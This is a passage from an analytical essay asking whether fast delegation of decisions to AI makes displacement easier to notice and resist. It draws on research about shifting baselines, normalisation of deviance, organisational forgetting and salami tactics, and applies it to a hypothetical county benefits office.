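Anthropic has also published data on how its customers use Claude. In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43 per cent of use was automation, where AI performs a task directly, and 57 per cent was collaboration. A later edition found that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The second figure covers businesses that build Claude into their own software, a use that favours automation from the start, so the two figures don't show that automation nearly doubled. Automation in this sense can also include work that a person checks afterwards. A translator who asks for a draft and then corrects every line in her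 own word processor might well count as having automated the task.

### The case that diffusion takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed the view of AI as normal technology, distinguish the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them and from the adoption and diffusion of those products across organisations. Each process has its own speed limit, so methods can improve very quickly while hospitals, courts and factories change slowly.

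Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose when they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required them to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Firms had to learn how to do this by experiment, industry by industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down where a machine could learn it, and because privacy rules and commercial secrecy prevent firms from pooling what they learn.

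They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could safely expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two reasons for such delays. Developers have to wait for experience to accumulate, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Hospitals have found that a tool that does well in its maker's tests can do badly on the ward. A widely used system for predicting sepsis, from the medical software company Epic, missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

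Within two years, 40 per cent of American adults had taken up generative AI, whereas personal computers reached only 20 per cent in three. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this shows AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. A computer was expensive, they argue, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and people who bought a computer may have used it for many more hours. They think AI adoption could even be the slower of the two, depending on how it is measured.

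Narayanan and Kapoor still hold this position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a long causal chain connects AI's capabilities with its effects on society, and that this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In their June 2026 essay on software engineers, they concede that AI has almost completely compressed the writing of code, but deny that mass layoffs will follow. Companies often blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had made them because of AI they had already put to work. The public may see displacement in redundancies that had little to do with AI, and fail to recognise it in offices where nobody has lost a job. Another of their essays, from August 2026 and listed in *At a glance*, covers two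 attempts to have AI agents do open-ended research. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they were working on rejected both results.

Some critics think the argument depends on a favourable choice of measures. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the figure for work hours in particular, and adds that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. People could therefore lose their influence even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace.

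The figures from AI laboratories are limited evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. In April 2025 they described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest, and fourteen months later they accepted that AI did most of the execution. That was a quick change, but they had always expected the timescale to vary by sector. Software has few regulators, nearly all the work is already digital, and programmers can often test a result within minutes. Anthropic is an extreme case even within software, because its staff make the tool, understand it unusually well and have strong reasons to use it. Evidence that people in ordinary organisations had stopped deciding and checking would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic's index points in that direction, but it covers one company over six months, with supervision still in place. For the economy as a whole, the evidence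 so far fits their view better than the alternative.

### Medicine, government, lending and hiring

There seems to be no measure comparable to Anthropic's index for the decisions that most affect ordinary people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that careless use of AI is common, but they call the inability to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use one of the most critical gaps in the data. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Census survey, puts AI adoption in finance and insurance at 33.9 per cent, second only to the information sector, but this figure does not measure how many loans a machine decides.

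The limited evidence from medicine suggests slow change. A survey by the publisher Elsevier, cited in the Business Standard column, found that clinicians made little use of AI for any particular clinical activity.

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, who will make an insurance claim and which children are at risk of mistreatment. In most cases the software used statistical techniques that were decades old, and the most modern methods did not appear at all. They rightly take this as evidence that AI spreads slowly where the stakes are high. But it also means that courts, insurers and welfare agencies were handing part of their judgement to formulas long before anyone spoke of AI agents. This is the slowest part of delegation and perhaps the most consequential.

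### A comparison with colonial pace

One way to compare delegation with colonisation is by the share of a domain that changed hands each year. The table shows this share for several of the measures above and for the fastest decade of American land cessions.

| Measure | Period | Change in share | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counties in which Native nations had ceded land | 1800 to 1810 | 10% to 34% | 2.4 |
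| US work hours that involve generative AI | November 2022 to August 2024 | 0 to between 0.5% and 3.5% | 0.3 to 2 |
| US firms using AI (narrower question) | September 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | about 3 |
| US firms using AI (broader question) | November 2025 to July 2026 | 18% to 22% | 6 |
| Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" | February to August 2026 | under 1% to 26% | about 50 |
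| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | February 2025 to May 2026 | low single digits to over 80% | about 60 |

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 points in half a year, or 50 points a year. The share of counties with a cession rose by 24 points in ten years, or 2.4 points a year. By this measure, delegation at Anthropic was about twenty times as fast as the American acquisition of land at its height. On the broader question, the number of firms using AI grew at two and a half times the rate for counties, while the share of work hours grew more slowly than the share of counties.

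The comparison depends heavily on the size of the domain. Anthropic is one company, and control of a small domain can pass very quickly. A single presidential order in 1864 left the Chehalis with less than a thousandth of their homeland, a faster loss than any change in the table. It would be fairer to compare a whole continent's land with a whole economy's decisions, but the only economy-wide figures available are for adoption and hours of use. Six months is also a short period to extrapolate from. At 50 points a year, Claude would lead all of Anthropic's research by early 2028, but the data don't show that the last quarter of the work will pass to it as easily as the first.

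Shares of land and shares of decisions are hard to compare in any case. An acre of good hunting ground was worth more than an acre of rock, but decisions vary far more in importance, and a count of them treats opening a file and denying a family housing as equal. The total number of decisions can also grow. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week, then brings in agents and the total rises to 8,000, the eightfold increase that the GitHub study found. If the people still write their 1,000 lines, AI's share has gone from zero to 87.5 per cent, even though nobody has given anything up. The land in a valley was fixed, so settlers could gain a larger share only if someone else lost land.

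A person and an AI system can also share a decision in many proportions, whereas a fenced field belonged to one side or the other. The person can in principle take the decision back the next day, too. Delegating a given percentage of decisions is therefore less serious than losing the same percentage of land. But the people living in a valley knew when they had lost it. A manager who has approved every AI recommendation for a year may believe that she still makes the decision, and no survey of firms would record the difference between approving and deciding.

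It is therefore hard to say how fast delegation is happening in general. Programming at the leading AI companies has changed within about a year, so almost everyone there can remember working without AI. If speed helps people recognise displacement, these programmers should be among the first to do so, but they are few, and their employers profit from the change. In American business as a whole, adoption is rising by a few percentage points a year, and delegation is probably rising more slowly. The change may be slower still for patients, borrowers and benefit claimants, who deal with institutions that were relying on formulas before many of them were born. Recognition could therefore come early in some occupations and very late in others, and the people who see the change most clearly may not be those who stand to lose the most from it.

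## Is fast change easier to notice than slow change?

The argument that speed helps people recognise displacement assumes that they notice a large change when it happens within their own memory. But people can remember how things used to be and still judge the present against the last few years.

The geographer Jared Diamond gave the best-known account of how people miss slow change. In a 1995 article, he suggested that the people of Easter Island cut down their last trees because the forest had vanished over decades, so nobody faced a decision to destroy it. In *Collapse* (2005) he used the idea of *creeping normality*, in which people come to accept a major change as normal if it arrives in small steps, though they might have fought it if it had come all at once. The steps are hard to see partly because conditions fluctuate anyway. A slightly worse harvest looks like an ordinary bad year,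 and after enough of them people expect less of an ordinary year. Archaeologists have since disputed much of Diamond's account of Easter Island, but creeping normality doesn't depend on it. Forgetting between generations would also have made the loss harder to notice, although it could play little part in a change that took five years.

Writers often illustrate creeping normality with the frog that jumps out of boiling water but sits in slowly heated water until it dies. Biologists dispute the story, and experiments on frogs are weak evidence about people in any case. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated water from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes, and a healthy frog tried to escape at 25°C. Carl Fratscher reported in 1875 that frogs stayed put until they stopped breathing if the water warmed by only about 0.12°C a minute. Modern zoologists mostly reject the story, and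 say that a frog will leave warming water if it can and will die if dropped into boiling water. In a 2018 test, 15 healthy bullfrogs all left a warming container at about the same body temperature, whatever the rate of heating, but the container was dry and even the slowest heating was faster than Fratscher's.

### How long do people remember what was normal?

Better evidence comes from posts about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, assuming that people remark on temperatures they find unusual. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in the 1980s. Some places and seasons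 had changed far more than others since then, so they could test whether people who had lived through several unusual years remarked less on the next one.

When temperatures were three degrees below the old average, people at first commented on the weather more than usual, but after more than five years of similar cold they no longer did. Comment on humid heat faded even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues infer that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago, giving most weight to the period two to four years ago. Five years is far too short for one generation to replace another, so mostly the same people must have revised their idea of normal.

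Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted and no longer minded. They measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, long after the remarks had stopped. Caseworkers in the county benefits office might similarly go on disliking the AI system's rankings for years after they stopped complaining about them. Their silence would make it harder for each to know that the others minded too.

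Suppose people judged delegation as these Twitter users judged the weather. The share of claims that caseworkers decide falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero, and everyone compares the present with the average of the years from two to eight years earlier, all weighted equally. If the fall takes fifty years, even at the end the present looks only 10 percentage points below normal. If it takes five years, the gap at the end is 83 points. The faster fall therefore looks about eight times as large. But five years after the faster fall ends, the gap has shrunk to 17 points, and three years later it has gone. It would shrink sooner if people gave more weight to recent years.

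Memory of the weather may be a poor guide to memory of work, because hardly anyone remembers the average temperature in the second week of March 1985, but a caseworker who spent ten years reading claimants' letters will probably remember doing it. Posts also show what people think is worth saying rather than what they believe. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show whether this loss of interest affects people's beliefs about climate change, which come from many sources, including their politics. Still, five years is much shorter than the memory assumed by the argument that speed helps people notice change.

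Moore and colleagues also applied their estimate to climate projections for the rest of the century, assuming very high emissions. Projected temperatures rise far above the 1981 to 2010 average, but stay only slightly above what people would by then regard as normal. About a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected. If people judge institutions in a similar way, they could feel little loss in any particular year, even over fifty years of delegation to AI.

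### Fast change can still come in small steps

An experiment with jars of pennies seemed to show that people miss a decline in standards if it happens in small steps. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of jars that each held about $10, with an estimate of the amount below each picture. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more, but there was a one in ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far out.

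For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Over the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the rates were 43 and 12 per cent over two rounds. The participants then estimated the contents of some jars themselves. The gradual group's average was $11.14, against $10.23 for the abrupt group, so the gradual group's idea of how much a jar held seemed to have risen slightly.

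These results are probably unreliable. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He also wrote that Gino had helped collect the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he had never had the raw data himself. *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an article in The Atlantic, reports that Harvard Business School found Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which she denies. That finding does not show that anything was wrong with the penny-jar data, but the failed replication is reason enough not to rest an argument on these results.

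Research on people's own misconduct is also divided. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) finds that people excuse their misconduct more easily when it grows gradually. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had first committed minor acts. Delegation isn't misconduct, so neither result applies to it directly, but together they make it hard to claim that people will generally accept in small steps what they would refuse in a large one.

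Even if the penny-jar experiment were successfully replicated, we would learn little from it about five years compared with fifty. The gradual change took ten rounds at a computer. It was gradual only because each estimate was close to the one before, and a five-year change can also happen in small steps. Suppose the benefits office goes from checking every ranking to checking none in five years. A caseworker who is there every day sees the change spread over more than a thousand working days, each almost the same as the last, while an auditor who visits once a year sees five large differences. If the change took fifty years, the auditor would also see only small differences. Speed may therefore help occasional visitors more than staff, and a claimant who applies every few years could notice things that her caseworker has missed.

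### Degrees, and yes or no

People also respond differently to the same trend depending on how it is presented. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed volunteers a graph of eighty winters in an invented town. One group saw the average temperature each winter, while the other saw only whether the lake had frozen. The graphs were paired so that their trends were equally strong. On a scale of 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and the freeze group rated it at 7.5. The freeze group even perceived a larger change in temperature than the group that had seen the temperatures.

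The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a modest effect of 0.4 of a standard deviation. The effect also appeared in a replication with 440 people and in another experiment with records from five real lakes, where the average ratings were 6.7 and 7.8.

Liu and colleagues think the yes-or-no graphs create an illusion of sudden change. None of their graphs for the invented town contained a sudden break, but in a further experiment 73 per cent of people who saw freezes thought there was one, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. People who thought there was a break also rated the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model that searches for the most likely point of change made much the same mistake. The model can treat small movements in a slowly drifting temperature as ordinary variation. It has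 less room to do this with a record of freezes, so it tends to find a year in which the odds of freezing seem to have changed.

These experiments did not vary the speed of change, and participants saw all eighty years in a study that took about two minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive the information year by year may react differently. But their explanation suggests when speed should matter. Suppose the share of claims that caseworkers read in full falls from 95 to 5 per cent, and that busy and quiet years usually move it 5 points either way. Over fifty years, the decline averages 1.8 points a year, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a busy year. Over five years, it averages 18 points a year, which is hard to explain that way. If the office had instead stopped reading claims in full on a particular date, people could have noticed at either speed.

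Speed should therefore help people most in noticing changes of degree, and delegation is mostly a change of degree. This supports the premise, but only if people can observe the quantity that is changing. People can feel the temperature, but an office may never count how many claims its staff read in full.

A rule can turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. If the county required a person to read every refusal before it went out, a union or a claimant's lawyer could point to the first one nobody had read as a breach. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend a clear threshold for unacceptable climate conditions. For delegation, such a threshold would help even if the change were slow, provided somebody checked whether the office kept to it.

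### The visible change may be the wrong one

Even if fast change is easier to notice, the fastest-changing part of AI may not be the part that matters for displacement. Companies announce new models and their test scores, and journalists report them the same day, but nobody announces that a caseworker has stopped opening attachments. The public could follow every advance in what AI systems can do and still know very little about what they are authorised to decide.

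The caseworkers in the benefits office went from reviewing every ranking to reviewing only the doubtful ones, probably without ever deciding to hand over the ranking of claims. Each of them decided several thousand times that a particular claim did not need a second look, and was right nearly every time.

Whether this process takes three months or ten years, they would have equally little to notice on any given day. Faster progress in AI may shorten it, because they would trust a better system sooner, but it wouldn't make any single skipped check easier for them or anyone else to notice.

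Announcements could make displacement harder to recognise. People who keep hearing that a new model changes everything, and then find their own work much as it was, may reasonably stop listening. If they lose interest in AI news as quickly as they did in unusual temperatures, many will have done so by the time their own office changes. This is speculation, and announcements could instead prompt people to look at what is happening in their own workplaces. Some transfers of authority are visible anyway. Staff notice when the county leaves a retired colleague's post empty, and Anthropic published the share of its code that Claude writes. The objection narrows the premise to changes that people can see, which excludes many of the steps in delegation.

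### How success hides the change

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints. In November 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of the seals, which the design did not allow for. They found erosion after several later flights too, but each time the shuttle had returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a clearly unsafe practice comes to seem normal because it does not cause a disaster straight away, and people misread, ignore or miss the warning signs in the meantime.

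This took a little over four years, in an organisation whose engineers knew the original specification and were responsible for noticing departures from it. The case counts against the premise that people notice a large change when it happens within their own memory. Some engineers did notice and object, including on the night before the launch, but they had to argue against a record of 24 missions that had all returned safely.

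On this account, a run of successes normalises a practice, and the number of successes probably matters more than the number of years. The shuttle programme took nearly five years to complete 24 missions, while an AI system can rank 24 claims in minutes. Fast delegation could therefore build a reassuring record much sooner than earlier technologies did, and that speed would help make the change seem normal.

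The system's record also becomes less informative as people check less. Suppose the office handles 300 claims a month, and the caseworkers check all of them and find no errors. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that the system gets fewer than one claim in 100 wrong, which is a good reason to check less, so they cut their checks to 30 a month. If the system later gets worse and ranks 5 per cent of claims wrongly, about 15 families a month will be in the wrong place in the queue, but there is a 21 per cent chance that a month's checks will find no errors. If the caseworkers check only three claims a month, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

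NASA's seals were dangerous all along, but an AI system may be as reliable as it seems, in which case checking it less is sensible and doesn't deviate from good practice. People can still lose influence even if the system never makes a mistake. Frequent errors would keep the caseworkers alert, but a reliable system gives them little reason to practise, and each month without an error makes their own judgement seem less worth using. Maps and calculators have reduced people's need to practise some skills for centuries without much harm, and most delegation to AI may be equally harmless. But delegation to AI covers a much wider range of judgements, including some that people use to decide whether they have delegated too much.

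### When speed helps people notice

Speed is most likely to help people notice a change when the changing quantity is visible and usually fairly steady, so that a large movement in one year stands out. It also helps if people check it from time to time, or if someone has recorded how things were. An office that recorded in 2024 how many claims its staff read in full could compare that number with the 2030 figure, even if everyone's sense of normal had changed. Without a record, people may have only a few years after a fast change in which the old arrangement still seems normal enough for them to feel its loss. They would need to discuss it during those years, because they may stop talking about it before they stop minding.

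Software companies come close to meeting these conditions. At Anthropic, Claude came to write most of the merged code in little over a year, and the company measured Claude's share. The programmers there almost certainly noticed. A benefits office might change just as quickly and meet almost none of the conditions, if the system rarely makes an obvious mistake and nobody counts the claims that staff leave unread.

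## Does it matter that people who remember the old ways are still present?

Suppose that people live as adults for sixty years and that every adult age is equally common. If a society hands over its decisions to AI over five years, about 92 per cent of adults at the end will remember adult life before the change began, compared with about 17 per cent if it takes fifty years.

This seems to favour the case that speed helps. But a person can remember that caseworkers once ranked the claims and still not know how to rank them, and someone who does know may no longer have any say. Turnover also removes leaders with outdated assumptions, not just people who remember the old ways, and most of those leaders will still be in place after a change that takes five years.

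### Forgetting between generations

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how turnover erases memory in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation then started from the smaller stocks. A scientist could accurately record every decline during her career and still have little idea how many fish the sea once held. Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old anecdotes seriously, such as one about a man who complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets.

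Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in conservation*, distinguish two ways in which people lose this knowledge. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. Disagreement between old and young does not show either without evidence that conditions changed. Papworth and colleagues looked for both kinds in villagers' knowledge of local birds, and Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) reports that knowledge was disappearing between generations.

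A five-year change leaves little room for generational amnesia, but it doesn't prevent personal amnesia. The weather posts suggest that people's sense of normal can shift within a few years, though they may remember birds better than temperatures. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the perceived baseline shifted with each generation, but only a few participants had forgotten changes they had lived through.

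Memory also seemed to affect whether people supported conservation. Older participants had a more accurate sense of how house sparrows and tree pipits had declined, and were more likely to support conserving them. Anthropocene Magazine reports this pattern for only two of the three most threatened species in the study, and older people may care more about birds for other reasons. Some other research has found no significant link between people's experience and their estimates of how common a species used to be. The younger supporters of the Māori King movement also give reason to doubt that resistance depends on personal memory.

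Young people can fail to learn what has been lost even when those who remember it are still there to ask, as happened among fishers in Brazil and Mexico. In the Brazilian town of Arraial do Cabo, 73 per cent of the older beach-net fishermen said that people had overfished a particular shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. In Mexico, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

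Fast delegation makes this less of a problem because there are fewer newcomers to tell. After fifty years, the memory of an office where people read every letter would have to pass through at least one generation that had never worked there. But even first-hand memories are an imperfect baseline. Imperial College London warns that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that memories cannot replace independent monitoring. A caseworker who dislikes the new system may well remember the old office as more careful than it was.

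### Renewal through turnover

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If assumptions within institutions also take a generation to change, fast delegation will leave people in charge who formed theirs when officials read the files they signed. A county director might still treat a signature as proof that somebody has considered a claim long after her staff have begun signing whatever the system recommends.

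Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared 3,076 narrow fields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar fields whose leading figures had not died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field than expected, while other researchers published 8.6 per cent more. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for the most influential work, with papers that ended up in the top 1 per cent for citations rising by about 38 per cent.

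So the loss of a leader opened these fields to new people and ideas, but Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields rather than a younger generation. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists accept new theories more slowly than novices. The stars also don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on the main US funding panels in the five years before their deaths, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure in her own field.

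This weakens the claim that institutions must wait for generational replacement. A county could appoint a director from outside, or voters could remove the officials who approved the system, well within five years. But the findings also suggest that one person's departure may not be enough, because in some fields a star's close collaborators seem to have kept outsiders away after the star died. An office could likewise replace its director but keep her deputies, its software contract and its way of measuring success.

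The comparison has limits. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results even to other sciences, and the new papers mostly added to existing work without overturning it. A field that loses one star scientist can draw on many outsiders who think differently. But if delegation spreads through every county within five years, a replacement director from another county may have the same outdated assumptions.

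Outdated assumptions can also be useful. A director who trained before the system arrived may insist that somebody read each refusal because she thinks a refusal requires it. Her successor may be better at judging the software and see no point in the reading. Replacing her would help the county manage its AI system, but the county might lose someone inclined to limit what the system decides. Whether slow turnover is a weakness therefore depends on whether people need new ideas to see the displacement or old expectations to object to it. I suspect old expectations would often matter more in the first years of delegation, though there is no direct evidence either way.

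### Do witnesses keep the skill?

An organisation can lose a skill while most of the people who had it are still alive. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that the American manufacturer Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell with practice, as economists would expect, to 226,000 for the 112th plane, about a sixth as many as for the first. Then they rose again, even though Lockheed had built more planes by then.

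Benkard tested several explanations, including a strike. The best-fitting explanation was that the company's experience decayed by about 4 per cent a month, leaving 61 per cent after a year, and that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next. Production swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. When a manufacturer cuts production, it lays off workers and often cannot rehire them, so, as Benkard notes, a company can lose experience even if no individual forgets anything.

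His estimate allows a rough calculation of how much experience survives a handover. Suppose an office's experience decays at Lockheed's yearly rate, *k*, of about 0.49, and its staff's share of the decisions falls steadily to zero over *T* years. If staff had been gaining experience as fast as they lost it before the handover, the fraction left at the end is (1 − e^(−*kT*)) / (*kT*). That is 37 per cent after a five-year handover and 4 per cent after a fifty-year one. A fast handover therefore leaves more experience at the end, but only briefly, since the 37 per cent also falls to about 4 over the next four and a half years.

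Lockheed's rate of forgetting may be much too high for other workplaces, because some of its workers' tasks came up only rarely and layoffs moved many people into unfamiliar jobs. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that American shipyards lost production knowledge during the Second World War, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and estimated much slower forgetting, possibly none. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tried to separate the loss of experienced staff from the decay of individual skill at ambulance companies, and found that the decay was sizeable. If so, keeping the same people is not enough unless they also keep practising.

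The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so its size is quite uncertain.

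The cause is uncertain too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, and busier doctors may miss more. Detection fell at every centre, but The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly, which suggests that local conditions mattered. According to Scientific American, Budzyń and colleagues think that constant exposure to such tools can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused. If they are right, the doctors may have lost attention more than ability, and might recover quickly with practice without the system. The study doesn't settle this. But if AI caused even part of the fall, it did so within months, in people who remembered working without it.

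### Jobs change hands faster than generations

How many people in a workplace remember the old ways also depends on how long employees stay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median employee's time with their current employer at 3.9 years in January 2024. In a typical American workplace, then, about half the staff would have arrived after a change completed four years earlier. Many of them would have done similar work elsewhere, so more of the staff would remember the old ways than their time with this employer suggests. That helps less if every employer in the occupation delegates at about the same time.

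In the second year, forty people at the benefits office could sort claims by hand. By the sixth, perhaps four could. If 15 per cent of the original forty left each year, about 21 would still work there in the sixth year. The 19 who left would have taken the skill with them, and 17 of those who stayed would be out of practice. The county could retrain those 17 more cheaply than it could train new staff, which is an advantage of fast delegation, provided that the county acts before they leave too.

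Employers can also stop replacing the people who leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. One explanation is that AI now does the routine work employers used to give beginners. But technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates discouraged hiring generally. Both could have hurt beginners in exposed occupations even without AI. The employment gap also doesn't show that employers have handed decisions to AI, since they might have given them to fewer, more senior people.

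If AI does explain much of the gap, its effects on skill will take time to appear. An office that stops hiring beginners keeps its experienced staff for years and may seem as capable as ever. It discovers the loss when they retire and nobody has spent a decade learning from them. Fast delegation could therefore cause a slow loss of skill that becomes obvious only after people have stopped paying attention to the change.

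### Standing to object

Someone who remembers the old arrangement, and could still run it, also needs a position in which others have to listen to her. A caseworker can bring a motion to her union or refuse to sign a decision she hasn't read. If the county makes her redundant, she can no longer do either, though she can still vote or write to a newspaper. A claimant may have a right of appeal whether or not she remembers how the office used to work.

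At Lockheed, the union contract protected senior workers' jobs and their place in the union, but it moved people away from the tasks they knew best. Senior workers facing layoff could take the jobs of junior colleagues, who could in turn displace people below them. Benkard writes that a single opening could affect as many as ten positions. The colonoscopy doctors also kept their professional authority while their unaided results got worse. If a hospital had wanted to stop using the system, its doctors would have been entitled to object to it but, at least for a while, less able to work without it.

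Speed alone does little to protect people's standing to object. A fast change may take effect before contracts and laws can be rewritten, so a rule that a caseworker must sign each refusal could still be in force when the system begins to refuse claims, and staff and claimants could invoke it. But an employer can also make many objectors redundant at once, which would end their standing while their memories and skills were still fresh. A fast change preserves memory most reliably, because skill lasts only if people stay and practise, and standing lasts only as long as the jobs and rules that confer it.

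## Does noticing fast change lead to resistance?

People who notice a loss may not resist it, though the argument that speed helps assumes they will. A caseworker may notice that her office is handing its decisions to AI, remember how it used to work and have every right to object, and still say nothing. Objecting takes time and may annoy her manager, and this month's change may not seem worth the trouble. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war, where a state that is losing ground must decide whether to fight now or accept a little less. They argue that the choice depends partly on how fast the state is losing ground.

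### Losses too small to fight over

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, which doesn't quite count. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. Each step is only slightly different from what they had just allowed. Strategists call this *salami tactics*, because one side takes what it wants a slice at a time.

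Schelling thinks it works because most commitments are vague in detail. A few drunken soldiers wandering over a border won't start a war, so every commitment has some threshold below which nobody acts on it, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A county might promise that a caseworker will decide every claim. Reading the file and choosing an outcome is clearly deciding, and reading the system's summary and agreeing with it probably is too. Clicking "accept" on forty recommendations in a morning may not be, but staff could move from the first to the last without anyone being able to say when they broke the promise.

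*Salami Tactics* (2021) models such behaviour with game theory. In the model, the losing side should accept a change if retaliating would lose it more influence than it expects to save, now and in the future. Suppose the caseworkers lose two units of influence with each transfer of decisions, and a strike would lose them ten but end the transfers. A strike makes sense if they expect ten transfers in all, because it would save them twenty units, but not if they think this transfer is the last.

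Speed affects how many transfers they count. A caseworker who looks five years ahead will count all ten if they come over five years, but if they come over fifty, she will count only one or two and let them pass. Similarly, according to *Salami Tactics*, a state that seizes things often and brazenly is more likely to seem impossible to satisfy, which gives its rival more reason to make sacrifices to stop it. But such a state also has good reason to make each gain hard to reverse before its rival decides what to do, and quick gains leave the rival less time to decide.

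The article assumes a lasting rivalry in which one side deliberately changes the situation at the other's expense. Delegation often has no such rival. A county manager who tells her staff that this is the last change may believe it, and if she has no plan for more, the staff can't infer one from her behaviour. They are then less likely to expect further transfers, and so less likely to resist this one, however fast it happens.

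Schelling adds that salami tactics do not always work. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba in small steps for a long time and then went too far. He suggests that a country that cannot define its commitments exactly may deter small intrusions by sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. A union could do the same by occasionally striking over something minor, though its members would have to be willing to lose pay.

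### When a losing side should fight early

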